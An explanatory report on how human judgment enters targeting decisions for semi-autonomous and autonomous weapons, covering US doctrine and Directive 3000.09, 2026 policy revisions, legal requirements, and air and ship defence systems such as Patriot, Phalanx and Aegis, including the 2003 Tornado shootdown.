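# Human judgment in targeting and firing decisions for semiautonomous and autonomous weapons

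## How a target is chosen and where a person decides

An autonomous weapon is one that, once an operator activates it, can select and engage targets without further action by that operator. To engage a target is to use force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, time its fire or steer itself, but its makers intend it to engage only what an operator has selected. Neither kind is new. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on the subject, told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that roughly 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. Many of these run on simple, deterministic software. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has styled itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

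Governments that buy semiautonomous and autonomous weapons usually say that human judgment still governs the use of force. US policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The rival standard in international debate is "meaningful human control," which requires that people understand, limit and be able to intervene in a weapon's use of force. Neither phrase specifies which person decides or when, so it helps to know how a strike proceeds.

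### The steps of a strike

Targeting is the military term for choosing targets and matching weapons to them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into deliberate and dynamic targeting. This edition dates from November 2021, and the Air Force still lists it in a 2026 set of doctrine summaries. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff identify early enough to include in a plan. Most planning cycles run about 72 to 96 hours, and once the commander of the whole force has approved the missions, the authority to engage passes to the crews who carry them out. Dynamic targeting deals with targets identified too late for the plan, and staff may have to complete it in minutes. Its six steps, which airmen call the kill chain, are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense's joint doctrine (2018) has the same steps.

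Suppose a surveillance drone spots a mobile missile launcher on a road, hours after the day's plan went out. People have already made judgments about force that bear on this target, without having seen it. Commanders have set priorities and an acceptable level of risk, and there is a no-strike list. Commanders have also issued rules of engagement, the directives that set out when and within what limits their forces may fight. Staff normally draft their contribution to those rules with a military lawyer's advice.

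The find step ends with a potential target: something on the road that meets the commander's criteria for a closer look. In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the object to establish what it is and exactly where it is. Air Force doctrine has three levels of identification: staff first establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and finally, where possible, its intent. Image-recognition software is suited mainly to identifying the type. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), maintains that forces acquire positive identification during mission execution only when targeting is dynamic. It places this identification in the fix step of a similar cycle that adds an "exploit" step.

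Tracking keeps the launcher in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again.

Most of the deliberation happens in the target step. Staff in the air operations center check the launcher against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval to attack. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. The decision to make this particular launcher a target therefore takes two steps, identification in the fix step and approval in the target step. US policy calls this decision target selection, and the classification of autonomous weapons depends on it.

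In the engage step, someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the operator of the chosen weapon, who must receive and understand it. The operator releases the weapon, and the operations center monitors the attack. Assessment follows, and with fleeting targets it may quickly lead to a recommendation to strike again.

The targeting process has no separate step for stopping an attack. A crew can hold fire until release, but whether anyone can call off the attack after that depends on the weapon and on a working communications link.

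Who holds the authority to engage also varies. The doctrine favors delegating it to the command post with the best picture of the situation and direct contact with the operators. For certain sensitive targets, someone above the commander of the whole force may hold it. In other cases, the operations center delegates it to an aircrew and gives the crew criteria to meet before releasing a weapon. The process can be much shorter when an armed drone detects its own target, because its crew may find and fix the target almost at once and then attack without a lengthy approval.

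The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that attacking a target quickly carries risks. Less time means less coordination and less thought about details such as fuse settings or the direction of attack. Crews may have to use whatever munition is already in the air, even if it suits the target badly, with a higher risk to civilians and friendly troops. The doctrine's remedy is to settle objectives, priorities and guidance before any target appears, so that more of the judgment happens in advance. Commanders were already doing this with ordinary aircraft and crews, and autonomous weapons shift even more of the judgment to before the attack.

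### Who selects the target

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a critical gap in that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definitions in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets US policy, still let readers sort weapons solely by who selects the target.

| Kind of weapon | Who selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Example |
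|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Depends on the weapon; sometimes nothing | A missile that homes on a radar the pilot has chosen |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, with the crew watching |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Little or nothing | A munition that searches an area for a type of tank |

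Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons because the weapon still selects targets, although an operator can intervene with a stop button.

An operator may select a discrete group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. A model of tank does not count as a discrete group. Horowitz describes to Schneider a munition that flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs one image after another through a classifier until one matches a Russian tank, which it then destroys. The person who launched it chose only an area and a type of vehicle, and the weapon selected the particular tank, so the US definitions class it as autonomous even though a trained person decided to send it.

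Horowitz's other example is a semi-autonomous weapon. A pilot believes that a hostile radar is a legitimate target and fires a missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises or controls the missile after launch. The radar might be on the roof of a school or hospital, as Horowitz points out, and the missile would still hit it. The term "semi-autonomous" is therefore a poor guide to how closely anyone controls a weapon in flight. It means that a person selected the target, possibly on weak evidence.

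### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate more often uses phrases that do not appear in the directive. A person is in the loop if they must start each engagement, on the loop if they can only monitor the weapon and stop it, and out of the loop if they do neither. The pilot with the radar-homing missile is in the loop by this definition, even though the pilot cannot influence the missile after launch.

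These phrases describe how a weapon is used, and the same weapon can be used in several ways. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, is a common example. Horowitz explains that if more missiles are approaching than the crew can handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. The crew then moves from in the loop to on the loop because someone judged that the situation required it.

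Some Ukrainian drones can continue to the target by themselves if enemy jamming cuts the radio link in the last kilometer or so, according to Horowitz. The pilot then loses the power to intervene without having chosen to give it up. How much human judgment remains in such an attack depends on whether the pilot had already picked the target or the drone picks it from a stored library. Under US policy, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes goes through the senior approvals for autonomous weapons, unless one of the directive's exemptions covers it.

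### Three things that "human judgment" can mean

An official who promises human judgment over the use of force could be describing any of three arrangements.

In the most familiar arrangement, a person approves each engagement, such as an attack on a particular launcher on a particular road. The main advantage is that the information can be recent and specific. The difficulty is attention, especially when the proposed targets come from a decision-support system, which is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve but does not fire. An approver who sees little besides the recommendation has little basis for judging it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can then turn approval into a formality. Schneider introduces the interview with Horowitz by saying that the real danger is less killer drones than "generals over-trusting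 their dashboards". The US weapon categories help little with this problem because the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons.

A commander can also exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing an area, a time period and a type of target and then letting the weapon work within those limits. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If they cannot, they must break off or obtain further input from an operator. The commander is judging a set of possible targets that no one has yet seen. That may be adequate for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but over a town for several hours it means predicting everyone who might pass through, which would be hard to defend as equivalent to looking at each target.

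Supervision with a veto reverses the default, so the weapon proceeds unless somebody objects. The veto works only if the supervisor can notice a mistake, understand it and act before the damage is done, which requires a readable display and enough time to use it. A supervisor who has both may still hesitate to overrule a system that has usually been right.

Forces can combine these arrangements. A ship's captain might set the sectors and target types in advance while a watch officer holds the veto. Judgment is also distinct from responsibility. Horowitz stresses that US policy, domestic law and treaty obligations together require human responsibility and accountability for force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. This requirement means that somebody answers for the strike, but it doesn't establish how much that person knew or could have changed.

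### What the law requires

All three arrangements must comply with the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. According to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), its rules on the conduct of hostilities are found mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and, in parallel, in customary law for both international and internal conflicts. The Protocol came into force on 7 December 1978, and 169 states were bound by it in April 2010, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States has signed the Protocol but not ratified it.

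Three of the rules call for judgment. Distinction, which the lawyer Queguiner describes as the basic rule, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, so an operator has to be able to tell an ambulance from an armored carrier. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, so a commander may have to leave a single supply truck alone while it is in a crowded market. Precautions require attackers to check their targets and limit the harm they do, as when a crew breaks off an attack because a school bus drives into view.

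The duty to take precautions continues during the attack. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organization that publishes guidance on the law of war, explains that the parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground. They must cancel or suspend the operation if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm proves excessive. This duty is hard to meet with a weapon that nobody can recall, and it becomes harder the longer the weapon stays in the air.

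None of these rules sets a numerical threshold. Queguiner still regards them as clear standards of conduct, and says their wording is flexible because attackers will sometimes make mistakes and military needs can be hard to reconcile with humanitarian ones. Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to do the weighing. On one reading, the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not specify who or what must perform it, so a sufficiently good machine might one day comply.

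Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Department of Defense separately requires legal reviews whenever its components intend to acquire or modify autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. These reviews can establish that a weapon is capable of lawful use, but they cannot account for the civilians near the target in a particular attack. Someone still has to assess the danger to them at the time or make a defensible prediction in advance.

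### Operating concepts, and four questions

Reviewers also have to assume some way of using the weapon. Armed forces set this out in an operating concept, which describes how they intend to fight with it, including who launches it, against what, on whose authority and with which checks. The US directive uses a similar term, "concept of employment". Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review enters formal development, officials must verify that its design and this concept together account for the risks to people and things that are not targets.

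How an army plans to use a weapon can matter as much as the hardware. A loitering munition, for example, is an expendable armed drone that waits over an area until it or its operator finds a target. Two armies could buy the same model under identical contracts, but one might require an operator to confirm every target on video, while the other might let the drone attack any armored vehicle inside a set area for an hour.

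Labels such as "semi-autonomous" or "human in the loop" are thus not enough to compare one weapon with another. Four questions do better.

1. Who decides? It may be a general, a staff officer, a drone pilot or, in part, the engineers who compiled the library of permitted targets.
2. How long before impact? A planned target may have had days of study, whereas a crew defending a ship has seconds.
3. On what information? Live video of the target supports a different decision from an hour-old location or a software score.
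4. Can the decision be reversed? This depends on a working link, on a weapon that can break off and on a person with both the authority and the time to make it do so.

In Horowitz's example of a radar-homing missile, the pilot makes the decision at launch, and nobody can reverse it afterward. The pilot fires in the belief that a radar is a legitimate target, but may not know about the building beneath it.

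## The US directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Department of Defense governs semiautonomous and autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter signed the original version on 21 November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the latest published version, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and every other part of the department. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress because it is not a statute, and the deputy secretary can waive some of its requirements.

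Officials presented the 2023 version as a modest revision. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the work, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change," according to Breaking Defense (2023). An official news story by Garamone (2023), *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, also described the core as unchanged and attributed the update to new technology, a reorganized department and a different security environment. The text grew from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense attributed the growth to ethical principles, a flow chart and a new working group, and found no major new limits on autonomous weapons. However, some of the smaller changes affect which weapons need high-level approval.

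### Which systems it covers

The Department of Defense applies the directive to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through testing to use in combat. The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, and physical attacks and non-physical ones such as jamming. It applies to crewed aircraft and ships as well as drones.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (such as wire-guided missiles), mines and unexploded ordnance. Most of these exclusions are easy to explain, because an unguided shell has no autonomy to regulate and a person steers a wire-guided missile. The exclusion of mines is harder to explain, because a mine goes off when something triggers it, with no operator present, and in that respect it resembles the weapons that worry people most.

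In 2023 the department added the exclusion for systems that are not weapons, such as programs that rank possible targets on a screen. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for changing this by treating the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is strong, because the decisive judgment about a target may be made in that software long before anyone launches a missile. But the department designed its review for weapons with a defined mission and set of targets, and would have to change it considerably to cover software that staff use for many purposes and update often.

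### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's central rule requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Because the rule covers commanders as well as operators, the person exercising judgment may be one who orders the attack and never sees the target. The judgment concerns the use of force in general, and the Department of Defense does not require a separate decision for each engagement.

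The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the department has a process for approving them. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." It also does not require a human in the loop. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to a "human operator," while the 2023 version uses only "operator." The edit made little difference because the newer glossary defines an operator as a person.

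Pentagon officials have nonetheless described the directive as if it required a human in the loop. In June 2026 a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" for any use of autonomous capabilities. The same month, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, cited an official as saying that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions." The first statement is wrong about the directive. The second might be true of current practice, but only if switching a ship's gun to automatic counts as the critical decision, which involves much less human control than approving each engagement.

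The department places duties on the people who use these weapons. The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and combatant commanders must use each weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing, operator training and approval. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator needs to perform and which the weapon will perform. They must also provide feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

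Switching off a function is different from recalling a munition in flight. Only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let its operator end an engagement. The directive's 2023 version incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, which come closer to requiring a general ability to stop a weapon. One of them, "governable," requires engineers to provide the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behavior, but it does not specify who would do this or how quickly.

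### Testing, and limits of time and area

Before anyone can rely on such a weapon, the Department of Defense requires rigorous checks of its hardware and software, followed by realistic tests of how it performs against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also look for emergent behavior, which nobody anticipated from the design. If the software changes after the first operational tests, they must test again to confirm that critical safety features still work. For weapons that use AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

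In 2012 the Department of Defense wrote that these measures would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. It softened this slightly in 2023, writing that they would provide "sufficient confidence." The newer wording is more realistic about complex software, since no test program can cover every battlefield, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The glossary similarly defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, and the department adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

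The requirement to finish an engagement within a set period also dates from 2012. The 2023 version added geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. The directive gives no figures for any of them because the standard is what the commander and operator intend, which may be a search of ten minutes or ten hours. The rule keeps the weapon within the commander's plan but doesn't restrict the plan itself, so any limit on a ten-hour search over a town would have to come from the law of war, the rules of engagement or the officials who review the weapon.

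### One weapon's path through senior review

Imagine the US Army wants a drone to hunt mobile missile launchers. It would fly to a square of desert ten kilometers on a side, search for up to an hour and destroy any launcher it recognized. Enemy jamming is heavy, so the drone has no radio link home.

The flow chart in the Department of Defense's directive first checks whether an earlier senior approval covers the weapon, or whether the army intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous one. Neither applies here, because the drone is new and would itself select targets from a general class, "any launcher". It also doesn't defend a base, ship or vehicle, and it does more than jam equipment. It therefore needs senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

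For a major program, formal development starts at Milestone B, when a weapon enters full engineering development. For other programs it starts after the preliminary design review. Research before then can go ahead without senior approval. Fielding covers any weapon available for operational use, including a prototype, so the army could not avoid the second review by sending a few experimental drones to a war.

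The army would send its request to the under secretary of defense for policy, addressed to the director of the office that Horowitz used to run. Development must be approved by that under secretary, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group supports them, with members from the testing, legal, acquisition and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel.

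At this first review, the officials check a design and a set of plans. The army would probably argue that people exercise judgment when they choose the square and the hour, based on intelligence that launchers are there and civilians are not. The officials would have to decide whether that is appropriate for this weapon. They would also need to verify that the drone stays within its time and area. If it could not, it would have to break off the attack, because it has no link for getting further input from an operator.

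A crane truck may look much like a launcher from above, so the drone's design and operating concept must account for the risk of attacking one by mistake. Reviewers also check the protections against failure and tampering, the test plans, the plans for following the department's AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

When the drone is ready for service, the army may not field it without approval in a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary. The army must now have demonstrated that the drone's capabilities, controls, doctrine and training allow appropriate human judgment. It must also have shown in tests that engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behavior. Finally, it needs a finished legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the drone's data, its surroundings and the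 way troops use it.

Approval covers only what the officials reviewed. If the army later wanted to hunt radars, or launchers hidden in a city, it would need to repeat both reviews if the new targets or setting differed "substantially" from the old ones. Substantial changes to the algorithms, the missions or the enemy's expected countermeasures would also require new reviews. The department does not define "substantially," but the working group will advise if a service asks. A drone that gets new recognition software every month could change a great deal through updates that each seem too small for a new review.

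### Exemptions and the waiver

Small changes to the imagined drone would take it out of senior review, or bring it back in.

| Version of the drone | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks only launchers that an operator has selected, and has no autonomous mode | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| It does the same, but chooses launchers itself if the radio link fails | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
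| It defends a staffed base against a swarm of incoming drones, and an operator can stop it | No | It is a supervised defense against equipment |
| It protects uncrewed boats on operations in the same way | No | The 2023 version added this exemption |
| It defends the base by attacking infantry | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover equipment, not people |
| It jams a launcher's electronics and destroys nothing | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

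The defensive exemptions exist because some attacks come too fast, or in numbers too great, for a crew to approve each shot. They apply only to operator-supervised weapons, so somebody must still be able to stop the firing. Both the Department of Defense's 2012 exemption and its 2023 version bar these weapons from selecting people as targets. The 2012 exemption covered only the defense of crewed platforms and staffed installations. The 2023 version added the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, where the argument from urgency is weaker because wrongly holding fire might endanger only equipment.

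The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would engage only targets that an authorized person had already selected. The newer version does not state this requirement, but the effect is similar because selecting targets after losing the radio link counts as an autonomous mode. The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" homing missiles, provided that procedures maximize the likelihood that the seeker finds only the selected targets.

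The directive's rules on human judgment, testing and controls still apply to weapons that are exempt from senior review, as does the duty to conduct a legal review. The Department of Defense also calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. But the three senior officials don't have to check that record, so people closer to the program will usually make the first decision about whether a weapon is exempt.

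The ordinary safety and legal reviews are therefore the main safeguard for exempt weapons, and the Pentagon has been speeding them up for counter-drone weapons, many of which would probably qualify for the defensive exemptions. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on these weapons on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible, but reviewers will have less time to notice that a weapon approved for an empty range will be used at an airport.

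In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can request a waiver. The department does not define "urgent" and sets no expiration date for a waiver. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 clause lacks that exception, but the services' general duty to conduct legal reviews is not among the requirements that the deputy secretary can waive. On a plain reading, the imagined drone could be used in war without the three officials' approval, but it would still need a legal review.

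### What "appropriate" means

The directive's glossary defines "operator," "failure" and "operating state," but not "appropriate." The US delegation to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons explained the term in an August 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction. The delegation wrote that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level could differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The delegation's main concern was that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators.

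Horowitz has defended the policy in similar terms. Before the 2023 revision he told Breaking Defense that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound, and in 2026 he told NOTUS that the current version was drafted to adapt to new technologies.

Critics of the wording reply that it sets no minimum. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, observes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. One group of officials might approve the launcher-hunting drone because a commander chooses the square and the hour, while another might reject it because nobody can call it back. Both groups could defend their decision under the directive, so the army could not determine what to build from the standard alone.

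The best argument for flexibility is that a single minimum level of human judgment would suit some weapons and not others. Requiring a person to confirm every target would be reasonable for a drone watching a road where a launcher will be parked for several minutes, but the crew of a ship facing a dozen missiles at once might run out of time. If the Pentagon relaxed the rule to suit the ship, the drone's builders could satisfy it with far less human judgment than their weapon allows. Technology also changes quickly, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned NOTUS that new inventions can make a policy outdated within six months.

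This is a convincing case against a single minimum for all weapons, but not against different minimums for different kinds of weapons. The department already sorts weapons by target and purpose when it decides which need senior review. It could use similar categories to set minimum conditions, such as a working radio link for any autonomous weapon that searches near a town. Instead, it has chosen to let reviewers decide what is appropriate for each weapon. Their decisions presumably give "appropriate" some practical meaning over time, but the directive does not require them to publish their reasons, and without those reasons outsiders cannot tell how much human judgment reviewers have accepted as enough.

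### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and called for a review every year after that. Trump's stated aim is for the military to adopt AI deliberately and keep it within the chain of command.

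The update must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, under which agencies are to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." They must also ensure that the technology is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing, and that no supplier can disable or alter it without the government's approval. Officials could therefore cite the policy to argue either for removing the senior review as a barrier or for keeping it to help ensure reliability and control.

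The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. The nearest term is "controllability," which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is closer to supervising a weapon than to choosing its target. Trump did not order the Pentagon to keep or drop the existing standard.

Some Democrats in Congress fear that the revision will weaken the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth to ask what considerations were going into the update, and had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS in June. Horowitz was less worried because he trusts the military to prioritize reliability. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that malfunction, but reliability is only part of the problem. A weapon could recognize launchers perfectly and still attack one that a commander would have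 spared because of the people beside it.

As of December 2026, the latest publicly known version of the directive was the one dated 25 January 2023. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed that version in mid-August, about three weeks before the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without publicizing it. It had revised its targeting doctrine that April without public disclosure, NDTV reported, and the president's memorandum also called for a classified annex.

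### The Senate's attempt to write it into law

Congress could make the standard harder to change. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's order. According to Liang, the draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. This goes further than the directive, whose central rule is that weapons be designed so that people *can* exercise that judgment. The draft would also put the existing review process into law, along with criteria for testing. The committee supports autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

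The draft is more detailed than the directive about what a weapon must include. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end its operation, and it would need fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. It would also have to supply adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic it uses to select targets. Those records could help investigators understand why a weapon chose its target in a mistaken strike. If the supervision requirement applies to every autonomous weapon, it would be very hard to meet for the launcher-hunting drone, which has no link through which anyone could supervise it.

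Most of these requirements apply to machines. They would let an operator stop a weapon, but they don't establish how much the operator must know about the target or how long they should have to consider it. NOTUS likewise found that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like. The draft would, however, extend the standard beyond weapons by forbidding the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment.

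The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, and the department would have to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. Much of the testing would depend on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds, as Liang notes. The office that promotes the department's responsible-AI guidelines had only three of its ten authorized posts filled in February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

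Horowitz supports legislation of this general kind, and told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved a less detailed bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave it more discretion. The Senate's version had not reached the floor in June, and Liang wrote that summer that it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass its rules on autonomous weapons. The status of those rules after July 2026 is unconfirmed.

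## Air and ship defense: Patriot, Phalanx and Aegis

An incoming missile may leave the crew of a ship or a missile battery less than a minute to respond, which is why the US directive includes exemptions for defensive systems. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system and the Patriot missile system among the weapons with autonomous functions that the United States has fielded for decades. Patriot crews have intercepted ballistic missiles, but Patriot and Aegis crews have also shot down friendly aircraft and, in one case, an airliner.

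### How the three systems detect, classify and engage

Phalanx is the simplest of the three. It combines a search radar, a tracking radar and a 20-millimeter rotary gun on one mount. Its computer measures the speed and course of approaching objects and discards those that are too slow or will miss the ship. The tracking radar then follows both the target and the stream of bullets so that the computer can correct the aim. In manual mode an operator orders the gun to fire, but in automatic mode it fires without an order and the operator can only stop it. Phalanx does not check whether an aircraft is friendly, so the crew must know what else is flying nearby before they switch it to automatic.

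Aegis links a warship's long-range radar to its missiles and other weapons. It also uses data from other ships and aircraft, and from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a coded radio signal to which an aircraft's transponder should reply. A missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken. In manual operation, sailors in the combat information center label each radar track as friendly, unknown or hostile, and the captain or a delegated officer authorizes a launch. Crews can also enter rules about a track's speed, height and heading. At the most automatic setting, Aegis fires on tracks that match these rules unless someone intervenes.

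Patriot is the US Army's ground-based counterpart. A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorizes it, whereas in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so a launch is more reversible than with the radar-homing missile described earlier. Hawley mainly complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement.

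### How many seconds a crew has

A ship's radar can't detect a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon. Radar waves bend slightly toward the Earth's surface, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, or about 8,500 kilometers. Geometry then puts the horizon of an antenna at about 4.12√h kilometers, where h is its height in meters. The missile's own height extends the range by the same rule, so the greatest detection distance is:

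d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) km

For an antenna at 20 meters and a missile at 5 meters, the radar horizon is 27.6 kilometers. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. At 900 meters per second, it takes 31 seconds.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because detecting and classifying the missile and flying the interceptor out to it take up part of it. To illustrate with round figures, detection and classification might take 10 seconds, and the crew might want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometers away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 meters per second.

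| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon to ship | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Less the last 5 km | 17 | 6 |
| Less detection and classification | 10 | 10 |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 5 | 5 |
| Left for the decision | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |

In those 10 seconds, someone has to notice the alert, check for friendly aircraft in that direction, obtain permission and fire. A practiced crew might manage this for one missile, but probably not for four arriving from different directions. Even if the crew fired the first interceptor immediately and took only 3 seconds to see that it had failed, a second interceptor would meet the faster missile less than 4 kilometers from the ship.

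Phalanx has still less time because it is the last line of defense. Published estimates put its effective range at about 1.5 kilometers, which the slower missile crosses in 5 seconds and the faster one in under 2. Nobody can usefully approve each burst in that time, so the crew must decide whether to switch the gun to automatic before the missile arrives.

Navies can gain more warning time by placing radar higher, though a taller mast adds little. Raising the antenna to 40 meters extends the radar horizon by less than 8 kilometers, which adds between 8 and 9 seconds against the faster missile. A radar aircraft at 8,000 meters has a horizon of almost 380 kilometers against the same target and could, in principle, give the ship several minutes' warning. The time available for human judgment therefore depends partly on how much a navy spends on sensors and data links.

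Engagements with ballistic missiles are also short, although the horizon matters less because the missiles come from high above. Hawley considers these engagements too complex and too fast for an operator to take part in directly, and supports highly automated defense against large salvos. An operator who distrusts the software and intervenes too often could let missiles through.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

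The engineers who built Patriot's automatic mode adapted it from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had few friendly objects to hit at that altitude, and letting a warhead through would have been catastrophic. Patriot operates lower down, among aircraft. Hawley recalls that early studies found its algorithms too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army grew more confident in the mode after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

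In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radars, coming straight at them. They checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply and received none. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry. They fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

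The inquiry found several contributing causes. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from around the world, which made them broad enough to match an aircraft descending to land. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not display. The battery could interrogate aircraft with the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

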